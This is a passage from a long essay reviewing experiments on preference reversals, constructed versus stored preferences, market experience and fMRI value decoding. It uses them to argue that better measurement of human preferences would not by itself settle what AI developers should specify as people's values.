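- If she takes the long shot over $5, and $5 over the safer bet, her choices form a circle.
- If she takes $5 over the long shot, she has overpriced the long shot, because she said it was worth $7.
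- If she takes the safer bet over $5, she has underpriced the safer bet, because she said it was worth $4.

People reversed their preferences at the usual rate of 40 to 50%. According to Slovic, only 10% of the reversals were circular, and in the other 90% choosing and pricing disagreed. Overpricing of the long shot alone accounted for nearly two-thirds of the reversals. "Overpricing" means pricing a bet above what the person's choices imply, and Slovic says the term does not imply that choices reveal the true preference.

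The same researchers also found reversals without any gambling, which trouble with probabilities cannot explain. They offered people $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years. In a direct choice, people picked the earlier payment 74% of the time, but they set a higher cash price on the later one 75% of the time.

### How the task changes the weights

A common explanation is contingent weighting, the idea that the weight people give each feature of an option depends on the task. *Preference Reversals in Decision Making Under Risk* (Kim, Seligman and Kable, 2012) tested this with 24 people, who each made 100 choices and set 100 prices. One randomly selected answer determined their payment. The analysis of reversals used 40 pairs of bets with nearly equal expected values, and participants chose twice from each pair. In 37% of the pairs, they chose the safer bet both times but priced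 the long shot higher. They did the opposite in under 1%.

Kim and colleagues describe the value of a bet with the formula

value = p × a^α,

where p is the chance of winning, a is the amount, and α is the weight on the amount. If α is below 1, probability counts for more, and the person avoids risk. If α is above 1, the amount counts for more. They estimated α separately for each task, and it averaged 0.77 when people chose and 1.03 when they set prices. For an 84% chance of $20 and a 24% chance of $70, the formula gives:

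| Task | α | 84% chance of $20 | 24% chance of $70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing | 0.77 | 8.4 | 6.3 |
| Pricing | 1.03 | 18.4 | 19.1 |

The safer bet ranks higher in the first row and the long shot in the second. Both bets have an expected value of $16.80, so the order flips at α = 1. Reversals are easy to produce because the researchers matched the bets closely. If the safer bet paid $30 instead of $20, the order would not flip until α reached about 1.48, and the safer bet would rank higher in both tasks. A modest change in weights can therefore reverse the order of closely matched bets while leaving the order unchanged when one bet is clearly better.

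The change in weights predicts the direction of the effect but probably not its full size. With these average weights, the formula gives the long shot a price only 70 cents higher than the safer bet's. On the pairs where participants had twice chosen the safer bet, they priced the long shot $10.37 higher on average.

Economists usually interpret α as a person's attitude to risk, which an AI system managing someone's savings would need to know. A device that could read the weight a typical participant was using would show about 0.77 while she was choosing and about 1.03 while she was pricing. Even if both readings were accurate, the developer would still not know how cautious the system should be.

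Researchers have proposed two reasons why the weights change. One is compatibility. A price is an amount of money, so setting one draws attention to the amounts of money in the bet. If so, reversals should be less common when the prizes are not money. Slovic and two colleagues tried prizes such as a dinner for two or a week's cinema pass, and the reversal rate fell from 41% to 24%.

The other reason is prominence, the tendency for the most important feature to count for more in a choice than in other tasks, perhaps because it makes the choice easy to justify. In one study that Slovic describes, people chose between two road safety programmes, and 67% took the one that saved more lives but cost more per life saved. Other people saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled it in to make the programmes equally attractive. Judging by their figures, only 4% of them would have chosen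 the programme that saved more lives. In another experiment, 41% of participants chose cleaner air over a better computer but put a higher cash value on the computer. These questions are much closer than roulette to the ones where people would want an AI system to get their values right.

Kim and colleagues also tracked participants' eyes. When people chose between bets, they looked at a bet's probability 4.3 times on average and its prize 3.9 times. When they set a price, they looked at the probability 6.1 times and the prize 6.7 times. The differences are small but in the direction contingent weighting predicts. They do not match the estimated weights exactly, since people weighted the two features almost equally when pricing but looked more at the prize. It is also unclear whether looking at the prize makes people give it more weight, or whether they look at it because they already give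 it more weight.

Lossy language cannot explain why people's choices and prices disagreed, because nobody in these experiments had to describe what they wanted. They saw the odds and prizes in full and answered by picking a bet or giving a number. Those answers are narrow channels too, but narrowness alone would add only random error to a person's ranking, so choices and prices should differ in no particular direction. Yet the researchers could predict the direction from the question. A procedure might still distort a stored preference systematically, but extra bandwidth would not remove that bias.

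### Could faulty incentives explain it?

The selling procedure rewards honest prices only under certain assumptions, including the independence axiom. Under this axiom, a preference between two options should not change when each is mixed with the same chance of some third outcome. People often violate it, so their odd prices might be a sensible response to how the procedure pays them.

Cox and Epstein (1989), in *Preference Reversals Without the Independence Axiom*, still found a substantial proportion of reversals with a different scheme. According to Collins and James (2015), in *Response mode and stochastic choice together explain preference reversals*, participants priced both bets, played the one they had priced higher, and sold the other for a flat fee. Tversky and his colleagues also made payment depend only on which bet had the higher price. Loomes and Pogrebna object that this gives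 people no reason to get the amounts right, so it is a poor basis for deciding which bet they overprice. The objection seems fair, but a reversal concerns only the order of the two prices, and the scheme does reward people for getting the order right.

### Could it be random choice?

People often give different answers to the same question on different occasions, and this is a more serious problem for the experiments. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested a simple version of the objection. Suppose a proportion p of people's true preferences favour the safer bet, and people sometimes misreport them, at one rate when they choose and at another when they price. Noise like this can produce lopsided reversals, for example if most people truly prefer the safer bet and make more mistakes in pricing. But the model also implies that

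p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / ((a + d) − (b + c)),

where a and d are the proportions of consistent answers in favour of the safer bet and the long shot, and b and c are the proportions of predicted and opposite reversals. In the first experiment a was 0.085, d was 0.459, b was 0.425 and c was 0.031, which gives about 0.29. No proportion p can satisfy this, because p(1 − p) is never more than 0.25. The other two experiments give impossible values as well.

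A subtler kind of noise can look like circular preferences. In an example from Loomes and Pogrebna, 100 people are equally likely to pick either bet and, on average, value both at the same sum of money. Their choices about the long shot are more erratic, so when the alternative is a slightly larger sum, they take the long shot 27% of the time and the safer bet 7% of the time. The chance that one of them takes the long shot over the money, the money over the safer bet, and the safer bet over the long shot is 0.27 × 0.93 × 0.5, or about 13%. The chance of the opposite circle is 0.5 × 0.07 × 0.73, or about 3%, so random variation alone makes the first circle nearly five times as likely as the second.

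Loomes and Pogrebna therefore asked every question repeatedly. In their main experiment, 184 participants chose eight times between a safer bet, with an 80% chance of £12, and a long shot, with a 25% chance of £50. They also chose four times between each bet and each of a range of sums of money, and the researchers used these choices to estimate the sum at which a person would pick the bet half the time. Participants also stated each bet's value directly four times, by moving a slider that always started at zero. The instructions avoided words such as "price", "buy" and "sell", to make the task as much like choosing as possible.

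When the researchers inferred values from repeated choices, only 13 people showed a reversal, 12 of them in the usual direction. When they used the median of the values people stated directly, 118 people did, 117 of them in the usual direction. Random error is an unlikely cause, because repeating the questions and taking the median should have removed most of it. The long shot's average value was £6.55 when inferred from choices and £18.32 when stated directly. For the safer bet, the averages were £8.18 and £8.87.

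The most striking answers came from 85 people, almost half the sample. They chose the safer bet all eight times, yet their median value for the long shot was above £12, the most the safer bet could pay. Occasional lapses seem unlikely to explain this.

Collins and James find a larger role for noise. They had 60 people make 90 decisions each, and fitted a model in which everyone has a fixed attitude to risk but chooses with some randomness. For prices in dollars, the model predicted the usual reversal in 21% of cases and the opposite one in 20%, but the observed rates were 45% and 3%. They also reversed the pricing task, giving participants a sum of money and asking what chance of a given prize they would want in exchange. For these answers, the model predicted 23% and 10%, and the observed rates were 17% and 10%. So random choice can account reasonably well for the reversals that remain when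 people answer in probabilities, but not for the lopsided pattern in dollar prices. The drop in the usual reversal also fits the compatibility explanation, since people no longer answered in units of money.

Their estimates of individual attitudes to risk are even harder to reconcile with the stored view. How cautious someone was under one procedure did not help predict how cautious she would be under another. The rank correlations were all between −0.16 and −0.03, where 1 would mean that people kept the same order and 0 that there was no relation. People who were more erratic under one procedure did tend to be more erratic under another, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.64.

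### Whether choice reveals the true preference

The best defence of stored preferences is now that choices reveal them without bias and prices are mistakes. Loomes and Pogrebna's results give this some support, since values inferred from choices rarely contradicted people's direct choices between the bets.

But the stated values were also consistent with one another: people who stated high values for one long shot tended to do so for another, with a rank correlation of 0.92. The stated value of the main long shot had a correlation of only 0.17 with the value inferred from choices about the same bet. Loomes and Pogrebna say they are agnostic about which response is the true preference, and use choices as a baseline mainly because most formal theories start from them. Someone who wants public money to save as many lives as possible might well trust the figures people filled in during the road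 safety study more than the choices they made.

A developer also cannot simply look for a second procedure that agrees with choice, because its answers may be less consistent with one another. When Collins and James asked participants for probabilities instead of prices, their answers agreed with their choices more often, but they also more often valued a bet above another that had the same prize and a better chance of winning it.

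## When experience makes preferences stable

A defender of stored preferences can fairly say that the gambling experiments show how people answer an unfamiliar question, since few people ever put a price on a bet, and that the same people know their preferences about coffee, commuting or food they have eaten for years. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999) think people construct preferences when they are new to something and develop stable ones with experience. In *Constructing Stable Preferences*, they give the example of a first-time parent buying a pushchair. He notices that some are heavy and some light, but can't tell whether weight is good because it adds stability or bad because it makes steering harder. A mother who has already owned a heavy one wants a light one and ignores the rest.

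If so, the stored view is roughly true of experienced people. But their preferences may have existed before the experience, or the experience may have produced them. A better sensor could have found them early only if they already existed.

### Discovered and inherent preferences

Charles Plott, one of the two economists who had set out to discredit the reversal experiments, argued for the first possibility in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). His discovered preference hypothesis holds that people have stable, consistent preferences but need practice to act on them. *Preference Reversal* (Braga 2003), a review of the experiments, describes three stages. At first people don't understand the task or its consequences, and their answers may be erratic or biased in one direction. With practice and feedback they learn the task. Finally they learn to anticipate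 how other people will behave, and their choices reveal what they wanted all along. Plott concluded that preference reversal is "a product of inexperience and lack of motivation" and goes away with experience in a market. In terms of the formula A = V + b(c) + noise, V exists from the start and practice shrinks the bias b(c).

The marketing researcher Itamar Simonson made a related case for what he called inherent preferences, stable dispositions that a person holds, perhaps unknowingly, for a long time before anything tests them. His example was a pillow he liked in a shop. *The Synthesis of Preference* (Kivetz, Netzer and Schrift, 2008) summarises his argument that psychologists had overstated how much people construct their preferences, partly because they designed tasks that made construction likely. People also find it hard to judge how good something is in isolation, so they rely on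 whatever comparison the experimenter supplies.

Kivetz and colleagues largely agree, but they separate general dispositions from preferences for particular products. Someone may have wanted lifelike computer games for years, but she could not have preferred the motion-sensitive remote of the Nintendo Wii before she had come across one. They also point out that demonstrations of construction often depend on preferences people already have. Suppose one flat is closer to work and another is cheaper. Adding a third flat that is slightly farther away and dearer than the close one, but still closer than the cheap one, tends to make more people choose the close one. This decoy only works on people who already prefer short commutes and low rents. One formula they discuss, from Tversky and Simonson, combines the two influences:

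V(x, S) = v(x) + θ g(x, S).

Here x is the option, S is the set of options on offer, v(x) is the option's value independent of the set, g(x, S) is the effect of the set, and θ is the weight on that effect. The formula does not imply that the effect of the set is a mistake, even though it resembles a stored preference with a bias added.

Bettman, Luce and Payne replied to Simonson in *Preference construction and preference stability* (2008). They argue that preferences can be both constructed and stable, which makes sense, since a person who works out her answer in the same way from the same memories will keep getting the same answer. They also find the idea of an inherent preference unclear. Kivetz and colleagues concede that it is currently difficult to test whether a disposition or something in the surroundings caused a particular choice. Simonson may have had a dormant liking for that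 kind of pillow, or something about the shop may have made it attractive. His later enjoyment of it doesn't show which, because Bettman, Luce and Payne note that construction can affect how much people enjoy a thing as well as how much they expect to enjoy it.

### Practising on unpleasant noises

Hoeffler and Ariely studied how preferences become stable in a domain where nobody had any experience. They paid 84 students to listen to sounds resembling an emergency broadcast alert. The sounds differed in loudness, length and the number of points they earned towards the student's pay. In a training stage, one group only read descriptions of sounds and another also heard them. A third group made easy choices, in which one sound paid more and was otherwise identical, and a fourth made hard choices with real trade-offs. All the students then chose between the sounds in each of the 45 possible pairs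 from a new set of ten, and heard each sound they chose. Finally, they rated the ten sounds by dividing 100 points among them.

Hoeffler and Ariely measured instability by how often students chose a sound that they later rated below the alternative. Among students who had heard the sounds in training, this rate fell from 35% in the first nine choices to 21% in the last nine. It also fell in the groups that had read descriptions or made easy choices, but showed no significant trend in the hard-choice group. Hoeffler and Ariely conclude that hard trade-offs stabilise preferences fastest, though their planned comparisons found no significant differences between groups in the total number of these inconsistent choices.

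Surprisingly, students who had practised on easy choices felt surer of their later preferences than those who had practised on hard ones. Hoeffler and Ariely suspect that the easy choices gave these students a false sense of knowing what they liked. A device that measured how sure people feel would have rated the easy-choice group's preferences as firmer, even though there was no evidence that they were.

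Their other two experiments used ordinary products. In one, 182 students either chose between two products or just read about them, then rated each feature's importance and gave the range around that rating they would accept. Those who had chosen gave somewhat narrower ranges, but on a two-sided test, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 11% of the time. The students were also answering on behalf of the average student, so the experiment is weak evidence about their own preferences. In the other, 39 students made 12 choices, each among three microwave ovens, and then rated all six ovens in the study. They contradicted their later ratings in 60% of the first six choices and 49% of the last six. They also chose faster as they went on and became more confident about how much each feature mattered.

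The students' choices became more consistent with their ratings, but from a low base. A student who picked ovens at random would contradict her ratings about two-thirds of the time, and these students still contradicted theirs in about half of their last choices. The later choices were also closer in time to the ratings, so preferences that drifted would produce a similar decline in contradictions.

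Even a clear gain in consistency has three possible explanations. Practice may have revealed a preference the student already had, in which case a good enough brain scanner could perhaps have found it on the first trial. Practice may have created the preference, in which case there was nothing to find on the first trial. Or it may have taught her a consistent rule, such as taking the quieter sound unless the louder one pays much more, which she can follow without caring much about either. Her answers look equally stable in all three cases, but researchers can try to distinguish them by training similar people differently. If practice reveals preferences, the differences in training should have little effect on what people end up preferring, but if it creates them, people should end up preferring what their training favored. If people have learned a rule, their choices should be consistent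 even when they have no stake in the options.

### Money pumps and markets

Chu and Chu (1990) came close to testing that last case. Their 83 participants chose between two bets and named fair prices for them, knowing that they would have to make any trade their answers implied. Whenever someone's choice and prices conflicted, the experimenters ran the kind of money pump Lichtenstein had shown her interviewee, but with real losses, and repeated it with the same pair until the answers agreed. Reversals fell from 29 on the first pair to 16 on the second and 7 on the third. According to Braga, the 29 people who reversed on the first pair needed 1.7 rounds on average to stop. By the third pair, one of the 40 people who had lost money reversed, compared with 6 of the 43 who had not.

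The lesson clearly stuck, but Braga notes that the participants never played the bets, so how much they liked them was irrelevant. They could avoid losing money by making their prices agree with their choices, whatever their original prices and choices had been. *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007) describes later experiments by Cherry, Crocker and Shogren in which the habit even carried over to imaginary lotteries whose prizes included seeing a grizzly bear. The main change was that people lowered their prices for long shots. They had probably learned a rule about pricing, since losing a few dollars could hardly have taught them how much they valued seeing a bear.

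Ordinary markets seldom punish inconsistency so directly, which makes Cox and Grether's 1996 experiment a better test of Plott's hypothesis. In one version, groups of five people named the lowest price at which they would sell a bet. The lowest bidder sold at the second-lowest price and the others played the bet. Another version used a falling clock price, and a third used random offers, as in the early experiments. Participants priced each bet five times, saw the results, and then chose between the two. With real money at stake, Braga gives these rates:

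| How people sold the bets | Chose the safer bet, priced the long shot higher | Chose the long shot, priced the safer bet higher |
|---|---|---|
| Second-price auction, first price | 75% | 8% |
| Second-price auction, fifth price | 28% | 33% |
| Clock auction, first price | 62% | 73% |
| Clock auction, fifth price | 31% | 64% |
| Random offers, first price | 73% | 11% |
| Random offers, fifth price | 40% | 0% |

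In the second-price auction, the usual lopsided pattern disappeared, and random error might explain what remained. This is good evidence for Plott's view, although some of the samples are small (the 64% is seven of eleven people).

However, the participants may have been copying the market. Their prices tended to follow the previous market price, which in this auction was the second-lowest of five asking prices and so usually lower than most of them had asked. Prices for long shots vary more and have further to fall, so this habit alone would remove many reversals. Loomes and colleagues call this shaping, and cite an experiment by Knetsch, Tang and Thaler in which ten people repeatedly traded coffee mugs. People came to offer more as buyers and ask less as sellers when the second price set the market price, and did the opposite when the ninth price set it. If trading simply helped people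 discover what a mug was worth to them, the direction of these changes should not have depended on the auction's rules.

Markets also correct only some mistakes. Suppose a woman values a bet at $4 but asks $7 for it. If the market price is $5, she misses a sale she would have liked and has a reason to ask less next time. If it is $3, she rightly keeps the bet and learns nothing about her mistake. Loomes and colleagues conclude that even if people have consistent underlying preferences, repeated trading should make prices accurate only for the traders on the margin, whose decisions set the market price.

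When they controlled for shaping in their own experiment, the gap between buying and selling prices shrank with repetition, but preference reversals did not. *Market experience eliminates some anomalies--and creates new ones* (Braga, Humphrey and Starmer, 2009) found that "just enough" trading removed the usual reversal, but more trading led people to make the opposite one. Participants showed little sign of copying market prices. Instead, they lowered their prices after bad outcomes, which long shots usually have. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that experience helps people discover a stored ranking, because someone approaching such a ranking should stop when she reaches it.

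Practice can also leave people with different priorities depending on what they practised on. Experiments in *Asymmetric dominance and the stability of constructed preferences* suggest that decoy options affect how much weight people learn to give each feature, and that the effect persists in a later choice task. A researcher who saw only the later task could easily mistake these weights for long-held preferences. But not every constructed preference lasts. Simon et al. (2008) conclude from their experiments that people construct preferences for the decision at hand, without binding themselves in future ones.

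### Orderly prices from an arbitrary start

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) gave the best-known demonstration that consistent answers can have an arbitrary origin. In their experiment, 55 MBA students wrote down the last two digits of their social security numbers, said whether they would pay that many dollars for each of several products, and then named the most they would pay. Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered about $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth offered about $16. Yet almost everyone offered more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball, and more for the better of two wines. Ariely and his colleagues called this combination coherent arbitrariness. People had no definite dollar value for a keyboard, but once they had a starting number, they priced similar products sensibly around it.

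They found the same pattern with annoying noises. The first price people considered affected how much they later asked to be paid to listen, though they consistently asked for more when the noises were longer. Loomes and colleagues cite this work as evidence that the influence of arbitrary numbers can persist in repeated markets.

Other researchers have replicated the effect with mixed success. Bergman and colleagues (2010) found it for consumer goods, but it was weaker among people who scored higher on a test of cognitive ability. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) found very weak effects for common goods and none for lotteries. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014) repeated one of the noise experiments and found a smaller effect that was not statistically distinguishable from zero. An arbitrary number can probably change people's valuations, but the gap between $16 and $56 is not a reliable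 estimate of how much.

Even a modest effect would make consistency weak evidence of a stored value. A student who offers $16 for the keyboard and $9 for the trackball is as consistent as one who offers $56 and $26. They seem to have arrived with a ranking of the two items but not with the amounts. This fits the view of Kivetz and colleagues that people often have a stored sense of which direction is better and work out amounts when they need them. Someone who knew a student's ranking could choose the keyboard over the trackball for her, but wouldn't know how much of her money to spend on it.

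### Which values are likely to be stored

Preferences are most likely to be stable for familiar goods. Loomes and colleagues cite work by List on sports card markets, where the most experienced traders had the smallest gap between buying and selling prices. Experience did not remove every anomaly, since even professional dealers sometimes valued a set of cards less when it contained more cards.

Familiarity may also need real consequences to make preferences stable. Bohm asked finance students and bank employees to choose between 1,000 Swedish kronor in three months and 1,200 in fifteen. When the payments were imaginary, between 62% and 81% of those who chose the earlier payment put a higher value on the later one, despite their knowledge of finance. When 32 students bid for real payments, 15% of those who chose the earlier payment valued the later one more, and 18% of those who chose the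 later payment valued the earlier one more. An annotator who rates a chatbot's reply to a stranger is closer to the people with imaginary payments, since the reply does not affect her.

People are also likely to have stored preferences when one option is much better for them than the other. Reversals of both kinds made up 45% of choices when Harrison used bets with similar expected values, but 10% when the safer bet was worth a dollar more. Strong aversions, such as a loathing of olives, are probably stored too. Hoeffler and Ariely cite research by Tybout and Scott in which subtle influences could sway people's weak evaluations, while strong ones based on direct sensory experience depended more on the information people had.

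The argument that settled commitments are stable rests mostly on inference. A man who has refused meat for twenty years has faced the choice thousands of times, often when refusing was hard, so he has had far more practice than anyone in these experiments. He may also have a rule he can apply to new cases. But the experiments used bets, noises and consumer goods, so they don't show whether moral commitments are equally stable, or whether he could say how much animal suffering would justify a given human benefit.

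People seem most likely to construct an answer when the options are new, when they have to turn a general wish into an amount, or when two things they care about conflict. The noises were new, pricing the keyboard required an amount, and the road safety programmes in the previous section involved a trade-off between lives and money. The underlying concerns can still be real. A voter may have cared about road deaths all her life without having a figure in mind for how much the government should pay to prevent one.

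Most people dislike their first sip of beer, and many later come to prefer the bitter kinds. Hoeffler and Ariely distinguish acquiring a taste like this from becoming more precise about what one wants, because the drinker's ideal has changed. A perfect reading of her brain at the first sip might show dislike, but it would poorly predict what she will order ten years later.

Time and practice may help with preferences that form through experience, even though higher bandwidth does not. Developers could have annotators spend an hour working through twenty hard trade-offs before their ratings count. Since the choice of trade-offs might shape what annotators come to prefer, it would help to give different groups different trade-offs and check whether they end up agreeing. Feedback is harder to supply. Braga observes that people get plenty of feedback on their choices of coffee and newspapers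 but much less on houses and jobs, which they rarely choose. Hardly anyone gets repeated feedback on how a chatbot should talk to the bereaved, and the people who know most about this are probably those who have been bereaved.

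## Predicting what people want from brain scans

The best support for the bandwidth claim is that brain scans taken before people answer a question can sometimes predict their answers. Researchers have done this for questions about snacks, household goods and everyday activities. What the scans measure is less clear, because researchers usually train their software on people's choices, prices or ratings.

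### The value signal

Functional MRI (fMRI) measures brain activity through changes in blood oxygen rather than by recording neurons firing. Active brain tissue draws in oxygen-rich blood, and the scanner detects the resulting magnetic change in thousands of small cubes called voxels. Each voxel gives a single number that rises and falls slowly. In *The Measurement of Subjective Value and Its Relation to Contingent Valuation*, Khaw, Grab and colleagues (2015) showed people pictures and descriptions for two seconds, and the average response peaked about eight seconds after each one appeared.

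Two brain regions tend to respond more strongly the more a person values what she sees: the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), low in the middle of the brain behind the forehead, and the ventral striatum, which lies deeper. Khaw and colleagues cite studies that found this for food, daily activities, charitable donations and ethical decisions. Some researchers have suggested that all human valuation may be visible in these two regions. *Neural mechanisms underlying reward processing and social cognition* reports that meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, have repeatedly identified both as central to reward. But they may have different functions. In a common task with money at stake, activity in the striatum reflects the reward people expect, while activity in the vmPFC reflects the reward they get.

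A common scale for sandwiches and donations would be very useful for value specification, because developers could compare things that people find hard to compare in words, without having to ask them.

### Predictions without a choice

In *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences Without Choices*, Smith, Bernheim, Camerer and Rangel (2014) tested whether brain scans taken while people were not choosing anything could predict what they would choose. Their predictions for new items and new groups of people were accurate enough to show that the method can work.

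Khaw and colleagues used a similar design. Thirty people lay in a scanner and looked at six snacks, six consumer goods, six daily activities and six environmental proposals. The researchers asked them to think about what each item was worth or, for activities, how pleasant it would be. After leaving the scanner, the participants bid for the snacks, chose between the consumer goods and rated the activities on a slider. For all three categories, activity in the vmPFC, the striatum or both correlated with these later answers, though by a lenient statistical standard. Across the six snacks, the average vmPFC response and the average bid had a correlation of 0.88.

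This fits the stored view, but it also fits the constructed view, because a scan of someone's state of mind should help predict an answer she has not yet formed. The researchers had also told people to think about dollar values, so the scans may have recorded them working out a price.

Seak, Volkmann and colleagues (2021), in *Single-Dimensional Human Brain Signals for Two-Dimensional Economic Choice Options*, studied how the brain combines several features into one value, the step missing from Byrnes's proposal to record fifteen reactions at once. The 24 participants chose between bundles of two milkshakes, one fatty and one sugary. The researchers varied the amounts to find pairs of bundles that a participant picked equally often. For example, a participant might be indifferent between 5 ml of the sugary shake alone and 3.5 ml of it with 1 ml of the fatty one. Connecting such points gives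 an indifference curve, along which every bundle is equally attractive to that participant. Each participant made 504 choices, enough for three curves with five bundles on each.

In the scanner, activity in the striatum, the midbrain and part of the orbitofrontal cortex, which overlaps the vmPFC, was similar for different bundles on the same curve and changed steadily from one curve to the next. The brain seems to weigh fat against sugar and arrive at a single quantity, so a developer might be able to read that quantity without choosing the weights.

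But the researchers drew the curves from each person's choices and then looked for matching brain activity. They always moved along a curve in the same direction, and they acknowledge that testing the amounts in another order could have produced different curves. The scan confirmed that something in the brain corresponds to the choices, but it did not show whether a different way of asking would have changed the curves.

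### How a weak decoder made people honest

One ingenious use of brain data involves people who know what they want but have a reason to lie about it. Suppose the residents of a block of flats are considering hiring a security guard. If each resident pays in proportion to what she says the guard is worth to her, she can save money by understating that value and letting her neighbours pay. Economists call this the free-rider problem. They have proved that no set of rules based only on what people report can always do four things at once: reach the best decision for the group, make honesty each person's best policy whatever the others do, cover the cost from within the group, and leave nobody expecting to lose by taking part.

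Krajbich, Camerer and colleagues got round this result in *Using Neural Measures of Economic Value* (2009) by adding a brain scan to the reports. Ten people each played 50 rounds in groups of 5 to 25. In each round, the participant saw on a screen that an imaginary public good was worth either a low amount to her ($0 to $2) or a high one ($8 to $10). She then reported "low" or "high", and the group got the good if the reported values added up to more than its cost of $5 per member. A program predicted her value from her brain's response to the screen, and she paid a higher tax if her report didn't match the prediction.

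The program does not have to be good at guessing. In a simplified version of the scheme, let q be its accuracy, T the extra tax for a mismatch and g what a person gains by lying. An honest person pays T with probability 1 − q and a liar pays it with probability q, so honesty is the better policy when

(2q − 1)T > g.

At an accuracy of 60%, the penalty T has to be more than five times g. A less accurate program needs a heavier penalty, and honest people will often have to pay it because of the program's errors. This is presumably why Krajbich and colleagues warn that the scheme is harder to make attractive to people who dislike risk.

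The experimenters had told participants that the program was right 60% of the time, a figure from an earlier test on 14 people. In the main experiment it was right 56% of the time, with a standard error of 4 points, which is not clearly better than chance. Yet people with high values told the truth 99.5% of the time and people with low values 96.5%. The groups achieved 93% of the best possible gain, compared with 23% for the best scheme possible without scans.

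The success had almost nothing to do with bandwidth. If the program's errors were equally common in both directions, a 56% accurate guess about two equally likely values carries about 0.01 bits of information. The participants' own reports supplied nearly all the information. Because participants got no feedback during the experiment, their reason to report honestly was their belief in the scan, not the scan's actual accuracy. On average, they guessed that the program had been right 64% of the time. For one session, a switched-off scanner that people trusted would probably have worked just as well. Krajbich and colleagues suggest that measuring pupil size or facial muscle activity might work instead of fMRI.

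A scheme like this might discourage annotators from misreporting, but it worked on values that the experimenters had assigned. A screen had just told each participant what the good was worth to her, so she knew its value exactly, and the researchers had perfect labels for testing the program.

### A null result for environmental policy

In Caltech's announcement of the experiment, Antonio Rangel, one of the researchers, imagined a government using brain scans instead of a vote to decide whether to fund a new highway. It would scan a random sample of the people who would benefit to find out whether the highway was worth the money. Unlike the experiment's participants, those people would not have been told in advance what it was worth to them.

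The environmental proposals in Khaw and colleagues' experiment are a closer test of this idea. After the scan, participants answered yes or no to a range of utility bill increases that would pay for each proposal. Governments use surveys of this kind, called contingent valuation, to put a price on things like clean air or the damage from an oil spill. For these proposals, though, activity in the vmPFC and striatum showed no significant relation to what people said they would pay. The vmPFC also responded less to the proposals than to the snacks, even though participants put higher prices on the proposals.

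Inattention is an unlikely reason, since the proposals activated the brain's attention network as much as the other items did. The answers weren't random either, because people gave much the same ones when the researchers repeated the questions. A group of 15 also bid on the proposals and chose between them, and their answers, bids and choices agreed moderately well, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.39.

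Khaw and colleagues offer several explanations. People may value a distant public good with different parts of the brain, or each person may do it differently, so that averaging hides the pattern. The scanner may not be sensitive enough to detect a weak signal among familiar goods. The payments were also hypothetical, and earlier studies had found weaker signals when nothing was at stake. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the signal tracked the daily activities, which were hypothetical too. The experiment can't separate the effect of the topic from the effect of the question, since only the questions about environmental proposals involved a payment.

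The null result is too weak to show that people had no value for the proposals until someone asked for a figure. With six proposals and thirty people, the study could easily have missed a modest relationship. The vmPFC correlation for the proposals was 0.34, which is weaker than for the snacks but not zero. Still, what people want from an AI system often resembles an environmental policy more than a snack. It concerns strangers and has no market price, and most people have never had to put a figure on it. Decoders have so far done best on preferences for things like snacks, which developers could have learned by offering people the food.

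### Forecasting what a market will choose

Brain data may have a clearer advantage in predicting what crowds choose. Genevsky, Tong and Knutson (2025), in *Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice*, used data from two experiments to forecast choices in internet markets. They compared forecasts based on participants' behaviour with forecasts based on their brain activity, and varied how closely the sample resembled the market's population. The accuracy of the behavioural forecasts depended on how representative the sample was, while the forecasts from brain activity remained statistically significant either way.

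This is a real improvement on asking people, and it could matter to AI developers, whose annotators seldom resemble the people who will use the product. Genevsky and colleagues think the signal generalises because early emotional responses are similar from person to person. People presumably differ more in what they do with those responses, because they have different budgets, principles and plans. If so, the signal comes before much of what makes people's values differ. It could help a company predict what will sell, but it would come too early to show a developer how people's considered opinions vary.

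The forecasts are also of what people choose, so even a perfect forecast of a market could include purchases that many of the buyers wish they had not made.

### What a decoder learns from its labels

In most of these studies, the researchers matched brain activity to bids, choices, ratings or market outcomes. A decoder trained on such labels has the same limit as one trained on people's reports, because it learns to predict the label. If s is the recording and y the labelled answer, then with enough data the decoder's best guess approaches

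E[y | s],

the average answer that goes with that recording. Better scanners and more training bring the guess closer to y. They don't change what y is.

The gamblers who chose one bet but put a higher price on the other show why this matters. Suppose a woman's brain is scanned as she looks at an 84% chance of $20 and then at a 24% chance of $70, before she knows whether she will have to choose or set prices. Suppose also that the scan records the exact odds and prizes as she understands them. Researchers train one decoder on her past choices and another on her past prices. If she is like the average participant in Kim and colleagues' experiment, the decoder trained on prices will learn to give the prize more weight than the one trained on choices, enough to reverse the order of these two bets.

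Two decoders are applied to the same scan of the same woman. The one trained on choices ranks the safer bet first, and the one trained on prices ranks the long shot first. Both are correct, because the first predicts which bet she would choose and the second predicts which she would price higher. A better scanner would show this conflict more clearly, since it would have less of the noise that might hide it.

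One could try to avoid the problem by ignoring the decoders and looking at the vmPFC directly. If it responded more strongly to the safer bet, perhaps that is the one she really prefers. This approach has some support. The signal has tracked bids, choices and ratings, and Khaw and colleagues found that the overall pattern held when they left out any one of the four kinds of item. When several measures agree, it is reasonable to think they are measuring the same thing, and to use the signal to settle a case where two of them differ.

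Yet scientists came to call this vmPFC activity a value signal because it matched what people said and did, mostly on questions where different procedures would have given similar answers. When a pair of bets produces a preference reversal, choosing and pricing give different answers. If the vmPFC activity matched her choice, we would learn that it resembles choosing more than pricing, and someone who trusted her prices could reasonably reply that the activity has the same bias as her choice.

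Recording from inside the brain does not obviously help. Skular, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromodulation of risk preferences encoded in human orbitofrontal cortex activity*, used electrodes in the orbitofrontal cortex and found slow rhythms that reflected stable differences in people's economic preferences, which is evidence that recordings can pick up something lasting. But Collins and James found that caution under one procedure did not predict caution under another, so a developer would still need to know which measure of caution the rhythms match. Skular and colleagues also made people more averse to risk by stimulating the same area, so an implant that can both record and stimulate might change the preference it is supposed to report.

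### Separate signals for liking, choosing and pricing

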